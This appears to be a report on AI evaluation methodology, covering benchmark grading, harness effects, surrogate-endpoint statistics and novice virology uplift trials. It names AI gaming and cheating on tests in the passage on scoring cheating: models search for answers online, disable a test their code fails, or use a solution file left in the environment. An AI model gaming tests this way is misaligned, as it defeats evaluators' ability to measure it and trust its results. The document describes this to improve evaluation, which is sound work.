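Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks did at least some of their scoring by checking whether the model's answer exactly matched the key. Exact matching gives the same answer the same grade every time, but it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. About a fifth of the benchmarks required structured formats, which can themselves be difficult for models. Evaluators can test formatting separately or let the model try again. If the score rises sharply when they relax the format, the original score partly measured formatting.

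Grading longer answers takes judgement. In 17.1% of the benchmarks, a language model did at least some of the grading. The International Network advises evaluators to compare such a model's grades with human judgements on a representative sample of answers.

A grader's overall rate of agreement with people can be misleading. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that passes everything will agree with people 90% of the time. Evaluators should measure separately how often the grader passes wrong answers and how often it fails right ones.

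They can also use the human grades to correct the score, using a technique called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the automated grader passes 70% of 1,000 answers. People grade a random 100 of the 1,000 and pass 66, while the automated grader passes 72 of the same 100. Its pass rate on this sample is six points too high, so the corrected score is 64%. If the automated grader passed eight answers that people failed and failed two that people passed, the correction has a standard error of about 3.1 points. Checking only 100 answers therefore leaves almost as much uncertainty as the choice of 200 questions in the earlier example.

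Evaluators also have to decide how to grade a model that cheats. The International Network lists several ways models cheat, such as searching for the answers online, disabling a test that their code fails, or finding a solution file left in the test environment. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR got three different estimates depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider them robust.

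The rule for scoring cheating can decide whether a model goes on to a laboratory trial. Suppose that in 100 attempts, a model succeeds honestly 50 times, cheats 20 times and fails 30 times. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. If models scoring below 60% skip the trial, this one skips it only under the first rule. That rule may be less strict than it looks, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Evaluators should choose the rule before testing and also report the results under the others.

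Evaluators can find cheating only by reading the model's transcripts. When there are too many to read, they can have another language model search them, once they have checked its accuracy on a sample that people have labelled.

### The harness

The largest differences can come from the harness. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material it can draw on at any one time. The 37-point gap is more than seven times the larger of the two standard errors calculated above. With a threshold of 75%, the two harnesses would lead to opposite decisions.

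Both scores are valid, but they have different uses. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the lower one as the fair basis for comparing models, because every model gets the same help. The higher score is more informative for a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous capability, because the developer has to consider the most effective harness that an attacker could realistically use. The International Network similarly advises evaluators to let the goal of the evaluation determine how strictly they standardise prompts and settings, but always to grade outputs in the same way.

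An evaluator who adapts the harness to each model by trying 30 prompts and reporting the best score may have found the prompt that happens to suit those particular questions. The International Network calls tuning on the data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests setting aside two to five questions for initial experiments, then using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

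These proportions are only a rule of thumb, and they make the final score on a small benchmark much less precise. If an evaluator keeps 50 of 200 questions for the final test, the standard error at a score of 70% rises from 3.2 to 6.5 points, even if all the questions are independent. A benchmark meant for heavy elicitation therefore needs many more questions than one that developers will run with fixed prompts.

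Smaller choices also affect the score. The Princeton researchers found that agents often handled a broken connection or a malformed response well but failed when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A provider may run a model with lower numerical precision or a shorter context to save money, so the same model can perform differently on two services. If the safety filters are on, the model may refuse to answer, which isn't evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

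To check for these effects, evaluators can change one setting at a time and report the range of scores. A range much wider than the confidence interval is a warning that the interval covers only part of the uncertainty. A score well below the developer's figure or other published results is another warning sign. The International Network recommends looking for such discrepancies in a small trial before running the full evaluation.

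### The team running the test

Two competent teams can follow the same instructions and still get different scores, because instructions leave some choices open. The most direct check is to have several teams independently run the same benchmark on the same model. Suppose four teams run the 200 questions once each and report scores of 64%, 69%, 71% and 76%. The standard deviation of these scores is about 5 points. In the invented example in the table, repeating the same questions gave a standard error of only 1.7 points, so most of the spread must come from differences between the teams. Only the team that scored 76% would send the model to a laboratory trial under a 75% threshold.

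A detailed shared protocol reduces this variation. NIST has drafted voluntary guidance for evaluators, AI 800-2, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. The draft covers three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. As Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, describes it, evaluators should:

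- document what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures it directly or only as a proxy
- design the protocol so that models are comparable, conditions resemble real use and costs stay under control
- guard against cheating, and take particular care in deciding whether to allow internet access, which can expose the answers
- report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

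In the draft, NIST identifies two sources of random variation, the model's inconsistency and the choice of questions, and recognises that the statistical analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and test conditions. It treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University objected to this in their comments and asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They have a good case when a developer needs to know what an attacker could achieve with many attempts. If the aim is only to compare average scores, it will often be better to spend the same money on more questions.

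NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version. The International Network's July 2026 guide still cites the initial public draft. In November, NIST opened comments on a separate draft about measuring uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Joint testing by members of the International Network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, is the nearest thing in AI to a comparison between laboratories. In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024 for larger ones, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and a form of hallucination. In the second, institutes tested two models in ten languages and compared automated graders with human reviewers. The models' safeguards varied with the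 language and the type of harm, and the automated graders were more reliable in some cases than in others. In the third, in 2025, institutes tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, and focused on problems of method rather than the models' scores.

These results are useful for writing a protocol. For instance, a developer that has validated an automated grader in English would need to validate it again before using it in Malay or Telugu. But the results don't show how much one model's score varies when several teams run the same benchmark independently, which a regulator would want to know. In the multilingual exercise, different institutes handled different languages, so a difference between two sets of results could come from the language, the team or both.

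A single testing body avoids the problem in a different way. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme, launched in July 2026, in which NIST tests all models with the same metrics and scoring, on data withheld from their developers. This makes the models easier to compare, but if NIST's set-up lowers every score by ten points, nobody will notice until a second team repeats the tests.

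## Testing whether benchmark gains predict results on the costly evaluation

A benchmark score can be perfectly repeatable and still predict results on the target evaluation poorly. The most direct way to check is to collect past cases in which someone changed an AI system and measured the effect on both the benchmark and the target evaluation. For example, a company's new support agent might score 3 points higher on the benchmark than the old one and, in an A/B test, raise the share of customer problems solved by 0.2 percentage points. With enough of these pairs of results, the company can estimate how well a benchmark gain predicts the gain on the target evaluation, and then decide which future changes it can release based on the benchmark score alone.

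Medical statisticians developed most of the methods for testing whether gains on one measure predict gains on another, because drug trials often measure something that changes quickly, such as blood sugar, instead of waiting years to see which patients die of heart disease. They call the quick measure a surrogate.

### From Prentice's criteria to trial-level surrogacy

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, he required that a test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually turn this into four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis patients, applies to relapses and later disability:

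- the treatment improves the outcome
- the treatment improves the surrogate
- the surrogate and the outcome are correlated
- after the researcher adjusts for the surrogate, the treatment no longer has a statistically significant effect on the outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the treatment to work entirely through whatever the surrogate measures. A doctor who knew a patient's surrogate value would then learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing which drug the patient took. Single trials rarely have enough participants to establish this, according to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a guide to statistical software. A small trial can also appear to meet the condition only because hardly any effect is statistically significant with so few participants. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled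 trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial protocols, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

Prentice's conditions are also hard to apply to AI benchmarks because they require both measurements on the same person. As Schultzberg points out, a benchmark scores a model's outputs, while the real outcome depends on what users do. The virology trial recorded whether each participant completed a task, but no participant had a VCT score.

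Trial-level surrogacy avoids this problem because it needs only one pair of numbers per experiment. Statisticians usually summarise it as R², the share of the variation in real effects that a straight-line prediction from the surrogate effects explains. R² ranges from 0, when the prediction is useless, to 1, when it is always exact. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments for the health system, considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for R² is at least 0.72, according to Weir and Taylor.

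Schultzberg used the two constructed cases described earlier to prove that neither property implies the other. A score can account for everything within each trial and still predict nothing across trials, because the relationship between score and outcome can change. An extra point on the benchmark might raise the outcome by a point in one trial and lower it by half a point in the next, and nobody knows the relationship in advance. A score can also predict perfectly across trials without accounting for everything within them, because each customer's score is a noisy measure of how much the change helped, and knowing which version the customer used still adds information.

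Weir and Taylor also describe a ranking of evidence for surrogates. It runs from plausibility at the bottom, through correlation across patients, to randomised trials showing that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. The argument that someone who can troubleshoot virology experiments on paper must be more useful in the lab rests only on plausibility, so it belongs at the bottom.

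### The surrogate paradox

Sometimes a change improves the surrogate but makes the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes it as the most unacceptable risk of relying on surrogates. One cause is a side effect that the surrogate doesn't capture, such as the longer replies that led customers to phone the helpline in the earlier example.

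The average score can rise while outcomes get worse, even if the new version has no side effects and better replies never do any harm. For example, a support agent might answer 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, for customers who solve their problem whenever the reply scores at least 5 out of 10. The old version scores 8 on the easy questions and 6 on the hard ones, so everyone succeeds. The new version scores 10 on the easy questions and 4 on the hard ones. The average rises from 7.6 to 8.8, but 20 customers now fail because the score improved only on questions where customers were already succeeding.

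The paradox cannot occur if the outcome never gets worse as the score rises, the change does no harm at any given score, and the change shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards, not just the average. The new support agent fails the last condition. Hsiao and colleagues note that a change can violate such conditions without causing the paradox, and that researchers can check them only in the old study, because in the new one they have measured only the surrogate.

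For dangerous capabilities, the worrying case is a benchmark score that falls while the hazard grows. A developer might remove some virology papers from a model's training data and train the model to explain things more patiently. The model then scores lower on questions written in experts' language but coaches novices better. Anyone looking only at the score would conclude that the risk had fallen.

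### How noise hides a real relationship

Both numbers in each pair are estimates, because the benchmark has a limited number of questions and the A/B test has a limited number of customers. If the company ignores the resulting sampling error, it will underestimate how well the benchmark predicts the outcome.

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, illustrates this with a support agent. Across many changes, the true benchmark gains have a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 percentage points), and the true gains in solved problems have a variance of 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.3 points). Their covariance, which measures how far they move together, is about 0.465. R² is the square of the covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

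0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6

Now add measurement noise with a variance of 1 to the benchmark gains and 0.09 to the outcome gains. The observed variances rise to 5 and 0.18. The covariance stays the same on average, as long as the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. The company therefore sees:

0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

Multiplying the true R² by the share of each observed variance that is real gives the same result. That share is 4/5 = 0.8 for the benchmark and 0.09/0.18 = 0.5 for the A/B tests, so the apparent R² is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A company that didn't know this might throw away a useful benchmark.

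The company corrects the estimate by subtracting the known noise from each observed variance before calculating R². Schultzberg's simulations used 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and noise as large as the real variation. The uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, while the corrected one was too high by 0.03. A single corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17.

The correction depends on good records. If the company understates its standard errors by 20%, a true R² of 0.6 is estimated at 0.34, which makes the company too cautious about relying on the benchmark. Other mistakes inflate the estimate and make the company overconfident. When it calculates the benchmark score and the outcome from the same customer conversations, the errors can move together and look like a real relationship. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the estimate in the simulation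 rose to 0.98. Keeping only changes that had already passed an informal check can be just as misleading, because it narrows the range of scores so much that subtracting the noise removes more variation than the data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this produced a corrected R² of 1.

### Which changes can skip the full test

A company can't decide whether to release a particular change from R² alone. Schultzberg converts the limit on the probability of each error (releasing a change that doesn't help, or dropping one that would have helped) into a threshold for the benchmark gain. The company releases a change above the upper threshold, drops one below the lower threshold, and runs an A/B test on anything in between.

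In the support example, the average change raises the benchmark by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05. If the true gains follow a normal distribution, the expected outcome gain after an observed benchmark gain of *x* is:

0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5)

The slope of 0.093 is the covariance, 0.465, divided by the observed variance of 5. Real gains scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. With an error limit of 5%, the predicted gain must be at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or 0.356 points. Solving for *x* gives a ship threshold of +3.79 points. The same calculation with a predicted loss of 0.356 points gives a kill threshold of −3.87. The thresholds differ slightly in size because the average change improves results slightly.

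Most changes are much smaller than that. About 7.1% clear the ship threshold, 2.5% fall below the kill threshold, and 90.4% still need an A/B test. Even a 2-point gain, which looks like a clear improvement on the benchmark, has a 19% chance of not helping customers at all.

The table shows how the result depends on R², with the same 5% limit and the same noise.

| True R² | Ship threshold | Shipped | Killed | Still tested |
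|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +6.28 points | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | +3.79 points | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.9 | +2.35 points | 20.3% | 11.1% | 68.6% |

Adding questions to the benchmark has a limited effect. With an R² of 0.6 and no noise in the new score, the company would still test 81% of changes under the same formula, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from how imperfectly the benchmark predicts the outcome. Accepting more risk makes a bigger difference, and with a limit of 20% the company would test about 60% of changes. Validating a benchmark to avoid one test in ten might be worthwhile when the test is a laboratory trial that costs $1.9 million, but probably not when it is an A/B test that the company could run cheaply during a normal release.

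These figures assume that the company knows the true relationship, but in practice it has to estimate that relationship from past changes. When Schultzberg simulated companies with 100 past changes each, about 3% of the changes they shipped failed to help, within the 5% limit. But one company in five exceeded the limit, and in the worst case across all the simulations, 17% of shipped changes failed to help.

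A hidden mixture of different kinds of change caused a larger problem. In another simulation, one change in five came from a group whose scores were only weakly linked to the outcome. The estimate of R² was about right, yet 26% of shipped changes failed to help, against a limit of 10%. A company might not notice, because it stops collecting outcome data on the changes it ships.

### A test on real headlines

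Schultzberg also tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a US media website that tested headlines by randomly showing visitors different ones for the same article and counting the clicks. Schultzberg started with 4,873 of the archive's 32,487 experiments, removed those affected by a known fault in the randomisation and those with too few views, and kept one comparison from each of the remaining 183 experiments.

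For the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, rated each headline five times from 0 to 100 on how clearly it told readers what they would get. The measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. With an error limit of 10%, a headline would have needed a gain of 134 points to ship, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. No headline scored badly enough to kill, so under the rule all 183 went to an A/B test.

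The benchmark probably failed to predict clicks because it measured the wrong thing. A headline can attract clicks because it doesn't explain what the article is about. Schultzberg chose this mismatch to show that a precise score can still be useless for predicting an outcome, so the result isn't evidence that benchmarks generally fail, though it does show the rule failing safely. He also split the headlines into ten types, such as those that added or dropped a feature, but had only 9 to 27 examples of each, too few to tell whether the ratings worked for any one type.

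### Graders that are less accurate on one version

More data can't fix a grader whose accuracy differs between the two versions. If its accuracy is the same on both, it can still understate the gain. For example, the old support agent answers 63% of questions correctly and the new one 65%, a real gain of 2 points. An automated grader that passes 90% of correct replies and 5% of incorrect ones from either agent would pass 58.55% of the old agent's replies and 60.25% of the new agent's. The measured gain would be 1.7 points, which is smaller than the real gain but still positive.

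Now suppose the new agent writes in a style the grader handles slightly less well, so the grader passes only 87% of the new agent's correct replies. The new agent's pass rate is then 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.3%. The company sees a loss of 0.25 points and may drop a change that would have helped. Running ten times as many questions will only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

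A grader's error rates can differ between two versions of a system, and one known cause is that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Swapping one model for another is therefore more likely to change the error rates than a small edit to the instructions, and a set of past cases that mixes both kinds of change will also distort the estimated relationship between benchmark gains and results on the costly evaluation. The company should have people grade a sample of replies from both versions, then calculate the grader's error rates separately for each. If it knows only that those rates differ by at most three points, an observed loss of 0.25 points could reflect anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2.

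### Why correlation across models is weak evidence

Developers rarely have hundreds of past changes with results on the target evaluation. They could instead check whether models with higher benchmark scores also do better on the target evaluation, but this comparison can mislead because newer and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 main benchmarks of a public leaderboard, which ranged from science questions to simulated office work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single statistical factor accounted for about three-quarters of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and a model's release date predicted half of the variation in that factor. Two scores that each tracked release date this closely, but had nothing else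 in common, would still have a correlation of about 0.5.

Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that standard methods for extracting supposed capabilities from benchmark scores often produce a proxy for parameter count. According to Zhu, adjusting for size in Kearns's data reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

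A substitute benchmark can correlate with the costly evaluation simply because newer models are better at most tasks. Across a range of models from 2023 to 2026, scores on a French poetry quiz would probably rise together with scores on the VCT, and perhaps with how much the models help novices in a laboratory, but nobody would use the quiz to decide whether a model needs a trial. A developer that cites a correlation across models as evidence for its benchmark should at least show that the benchmark predicts the result of the costly evaluation better than release date or a general capability index does.

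There is some evidence that benchmarks can pass this kind of test. Zhu predicted scores on each of four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, from scores on the other 11 benchmarks. With linear methods, which fitted best, several factors predicted slightly better than a single general factor, but with methods based on decision trees they predicted worse. The predictors for each economic benchmark included the other three, and the study did not test predictions of performance on real paid work.

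Schultzberg describes comparing models as the extreme case of a mistake he calls pooling. In his example, there are two classes of change, such as prompt edits and model swaps. Within each class, the score and the outcome are unrelated, but one class tends to lower both by three points and the other tends to raise both by three. Pooling all the changes gives an R² of 0.81, which is high enough to make the score look like a good surrogate, even though it can't predict the result of any particular prompt edit or model swap.

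A better design would hold general capability fixed. A developer could take one model, train a copy to forget laboratory virology, check that the copy's scores on unrelated benchmarks haven't changed, and give each version to a different group of novices. If the groups perform differently, release date and model size can't explain the difference. Switching a search tool on or off would give a similar comparison.

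### Too few paired results

For dangerous capabilities, the main obstacle is that few benchmark results can be paired with results from the costly evaluation. Hong and colleagues write that few studies have tested whether benchmark performance carries over to physical laboratories, and that most public studies with human participants have involved planning protocols or finding information in text.

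Suppose researchers had run trials on five models and found a correlation of 0.95 between the benchmark score and the help that novices received. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from 0.42 to almost 1, so R² could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.99. To raise the lower end of the R² range to IQWiG's threshold of 0.72, they would need about 15 trials with the same correlation. At $1.9 million each, these would cost $28.5 million, and at METR's suggested rate of two a year they would take more than seven years. If the correlation were 0.9, they would need about 82 trials.

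Noise in the trials would make such a high correlation unlikely. If 20% of novices succeed in each of two groups of 75, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 6.5 percentage points. If the true benefit varied across models with a standard deviation of the same size, this noise would halve the apparent R², as it does in the support example. Subtracting the noise would not help much with so few trials, because the variance would be very uncertain.

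Statisticians have several methods for making better use of scarce outcome data, but each needs something that is missing here. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) improves on prediction-powered inference, the technique described earlier for correcting an automated grader with a sample of human grades. Its method combines many predictions with a smaller number of true outcomes and, in large samples, is never less precise than using the true outcomes alone. It could make a trial cheaper by letting researchers measure the final result for only some participants. But it needs true outcomes from the same population, so it can't supply the result for a new model that no novice has used.

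Hsiao and colleagues start from a single earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. They simulate many ways in which the relationship between the two could differ in a new study, and calculate how often the new treatment would turn out to be harmful. If only an extreme difference would reverse the conclusion, the surrogate is fairly safe to use. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) extends this method to several earlier studies. Both versions suit a field with few trials, but someone still has to decide how large a difference is plausible. The single-study version also needs a surrogate value for each participant, which a benchmark of the model doesn't provide. Assessing each novice's written plan before the laboratory work might provide one.

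Language models could also play the part of the novices. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examines this approach for product experiments and concludes that tests on simulated users give correct results "only by assumption", and that nobody can verify the assumption for a truly novel treatment. A new frontier model is close to being such a treatment. Simulated novices might help in designing a trial, but their results shouldn't count as additional pairs.

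### What assumptions can and cannot supply

When data are scarce, a developer has to rely on assumptions, some much easier to check than others. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides them into two kinds. Task assumptions are about whether the benchmark's questions and conversations resemble real ones, and researchers can test them with records of conversations. Outcome assumptions, which no benchmark can test, are about what people do with the answers and how those people fare as a result.

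For example, Raman and colleagues reanalyse a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. The reanalysis starts with the benchmark conditions and relaxes one assumption at a time.

| Conditions | Correct condition identified |
|---|---|
| Doctors write a complete description in a single prompt | 95% |
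| Patients write the description in a single prompt | 83% |
| Patients and the model have a conversation | 64% |
| People talk to the model and then decide for themselves | 34% |

The first two steps account for 31 of the 61 points lost, and a better benchmark could measure that loss by using patients' own words and longer conversations. The other 30 points depend on human decisions, so measuring them requires an experiment with people.

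The even split comes from one study and may not hold elsewhere. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that each task assumption's contribution depends on the order in which they relax the assumptions. The last 30 points are also a remainder, so they include anything the earlier steps failed to reproduce.

The same division is useful for the VCT. The task assumption is that its questions resemble the ones novices ask. Researchers could collect questions from novices in a laboratory, put them to a new model and have virologists grade the answers, without running another full trial. The outcome assumption is that a novice recognises good advice, follows it correctly and keeps the samples free of contamination, which the developer can test only by having people do the laboratory work.

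A developer who wants to rule out a danger might reply that it doesn't need to predict how well novices do with a model, only to show that they do no better than the model alone. Two studies offer some support for this. In the medical trial, people using the models did much worse than the models did alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, but models working alone often beat them. If models always did at least as well alone, a model's own score would be an upper limit on what a novice could achieve with it, and a low score would be reassuring even without a precise estimate of how the model's score relates to novices' results.

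A model's own performance is not always a ceiling on what novices can achieve with its help. A novice can look at the dish, try again the next day, search the internet and ask a second model, while the model taking the test can do few of these things. The ceiling is therefore an assumption too, although it is easier to test than a full statistical relationship. Estimating R² well takes dozens of trials, whereas a single trial in which novices clearly outperformed the model they were using would show that the ceiling does not hold.

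## Cases in which benchmarks were compared with the evaluations they replace

Only a few studies let us directly compare a benchmark with the kind of evaluation it might replace. Most come from biology and medicine, and a smaller number cover software agents that deal with customers. People working with a model often do worse than the model alone, but the gap varies widely. Members of the public who consulted a chatbot recognised a medical condition about a third as often as the chatbot did alone. Medical students with a chatbot, however, got more than twice as many diagnoses right as students without one.

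### Novices in a virology laboratory

OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on the VCT. That result compares a model with experts, whereas the trial by Hong and colleagues compared novices with and without AI. The VCT score suggested that AI would help novices a great deal, but no formula converts it into the difference the trial measured, so anyone who used the score to predict the trial's result had to guess.

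Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected such guesses from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and reported them in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had assumed 18.8% and 40.4% when planning their trial. Both pairs of figures imply that AI would slightly more than double the success rate. The forecasters knew about more than benchmark scores, so their error doesn't come purely from the benchmarks, but nobody seems to have made a numerical prediction from the scores alone.

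Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates. Half of all participants came from biological fields, although none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions for reaching them, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production.

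The table's success rates for individual tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (a warm-up task) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
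| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the last row, 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who did not have AI. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

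The AI group had a higher success rate than the internet group on two of the three core tasks, but a smaller share of it completed all three. If success on each task were independent of the others, multiplying the success rates would predict that about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would complete all three. The actual shares were higher because people who completed one difficult task were more likely to complete another. A developer therefore can't predict how much a model helps with the whole process by multiplying the results for each step.

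Cell culture was the only task on which AI may have made a clear difference. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was significant among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (79.7% with AI, 62.5% without). The second analysis excludes 25 people and is one of several comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than it appears.

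Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead on 21 of them, though Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17. The steps are not independent, because someone who gives up early on a task also fails all its later steps. A further statistical analysis of how far people got put the probability that AI helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that the success rate on the core sequence was 1.32 times as high with AI as without it (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a typical new task of the same kind, the estimate was 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62). AI probably helped a little but may have had no effect, and it is unlikely to have made the average novice more than 2.6 times as successful.

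Because so few people succeeded, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. It therefore does not prove that mid-2025 models gave novices no help. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance if AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold improvement at such low success rates, a trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group.

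### What the forecasters got wrong

The forecast that 27% of novices in the AI group would succeed was clearly too high. Only 4 of the 77 did, and the 95% confidence interval for the group's success rate extends only to about 13%. The forecast of 12% for the internet group is compatible with the data, since that group's interval extends to about 15%. The forecasters also expected AI to double the success rate. A doubling falls just inside the interval for the pooled estimate, so the trial can't establish that they were wrong about this.

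The virologists' forecasts of the success rate were the furthest off. Their median predictions were 30% without AI and 40% with it, compared with 8% and 16% from the superforecasters. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. Yet the virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, almost exactly the pooled estimate for the core tasks. With 17 virologists in the survey, none of the differences between groups of forecasters was statistically significant.

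Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3% before the trial result and 0.2% after it. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. They seem to have thought that the trial measured something relevant to the risk, but that much else affected it too.

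### Why the laboratory results fell short of the scores

Part of the problem was that the models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for molecular cloning, though they gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. The AI group submitted its first orders for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their results on a benchmark of cloning scenarios, but those good scores did not carry over to practical cloning work.

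Text may also be a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without access became more convinced that it would have helped.

Participants may have used the models badly, but the evidence for this is mixed. Some hardly used them, while others used more than a million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, but they weren't necessarily more skilled at using the models, and four hours of training may not have been enough. Hong and colleagues think that benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps untrained novices and that their own trial may understate how much it could help practised ones.

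### Novices answering benchmark questions

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on biology benchmarks, including the VCT, without any laboratory work. They used several of the models from Active Site's trial, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, attempted longer computer-based tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

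AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The experts had no AI and were allowed only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead may come from having more time. A few participants also found questions from two of the benchmarks online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early on one of those benchmarks.

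The ratios of 4.16 and 1.42 aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies measured different outcomes (accuracy on questions and success at laboratory tasks) and recruited different people. Still, the difference is large, and novices in both studies had to question the models themselves and judge the answers, so poor questioning is unlikely to explain the whole gap between VCT scores and laboratory results. The difference also means that a developer can't substitute uplift on written questions for uplift in a laboratory, even though both involve human participants.

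### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller laboratory trial had a more encouraging result for AI, but it included too few people to establish much. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Each attempted a common three-day procedure and got a second try if the first failed.

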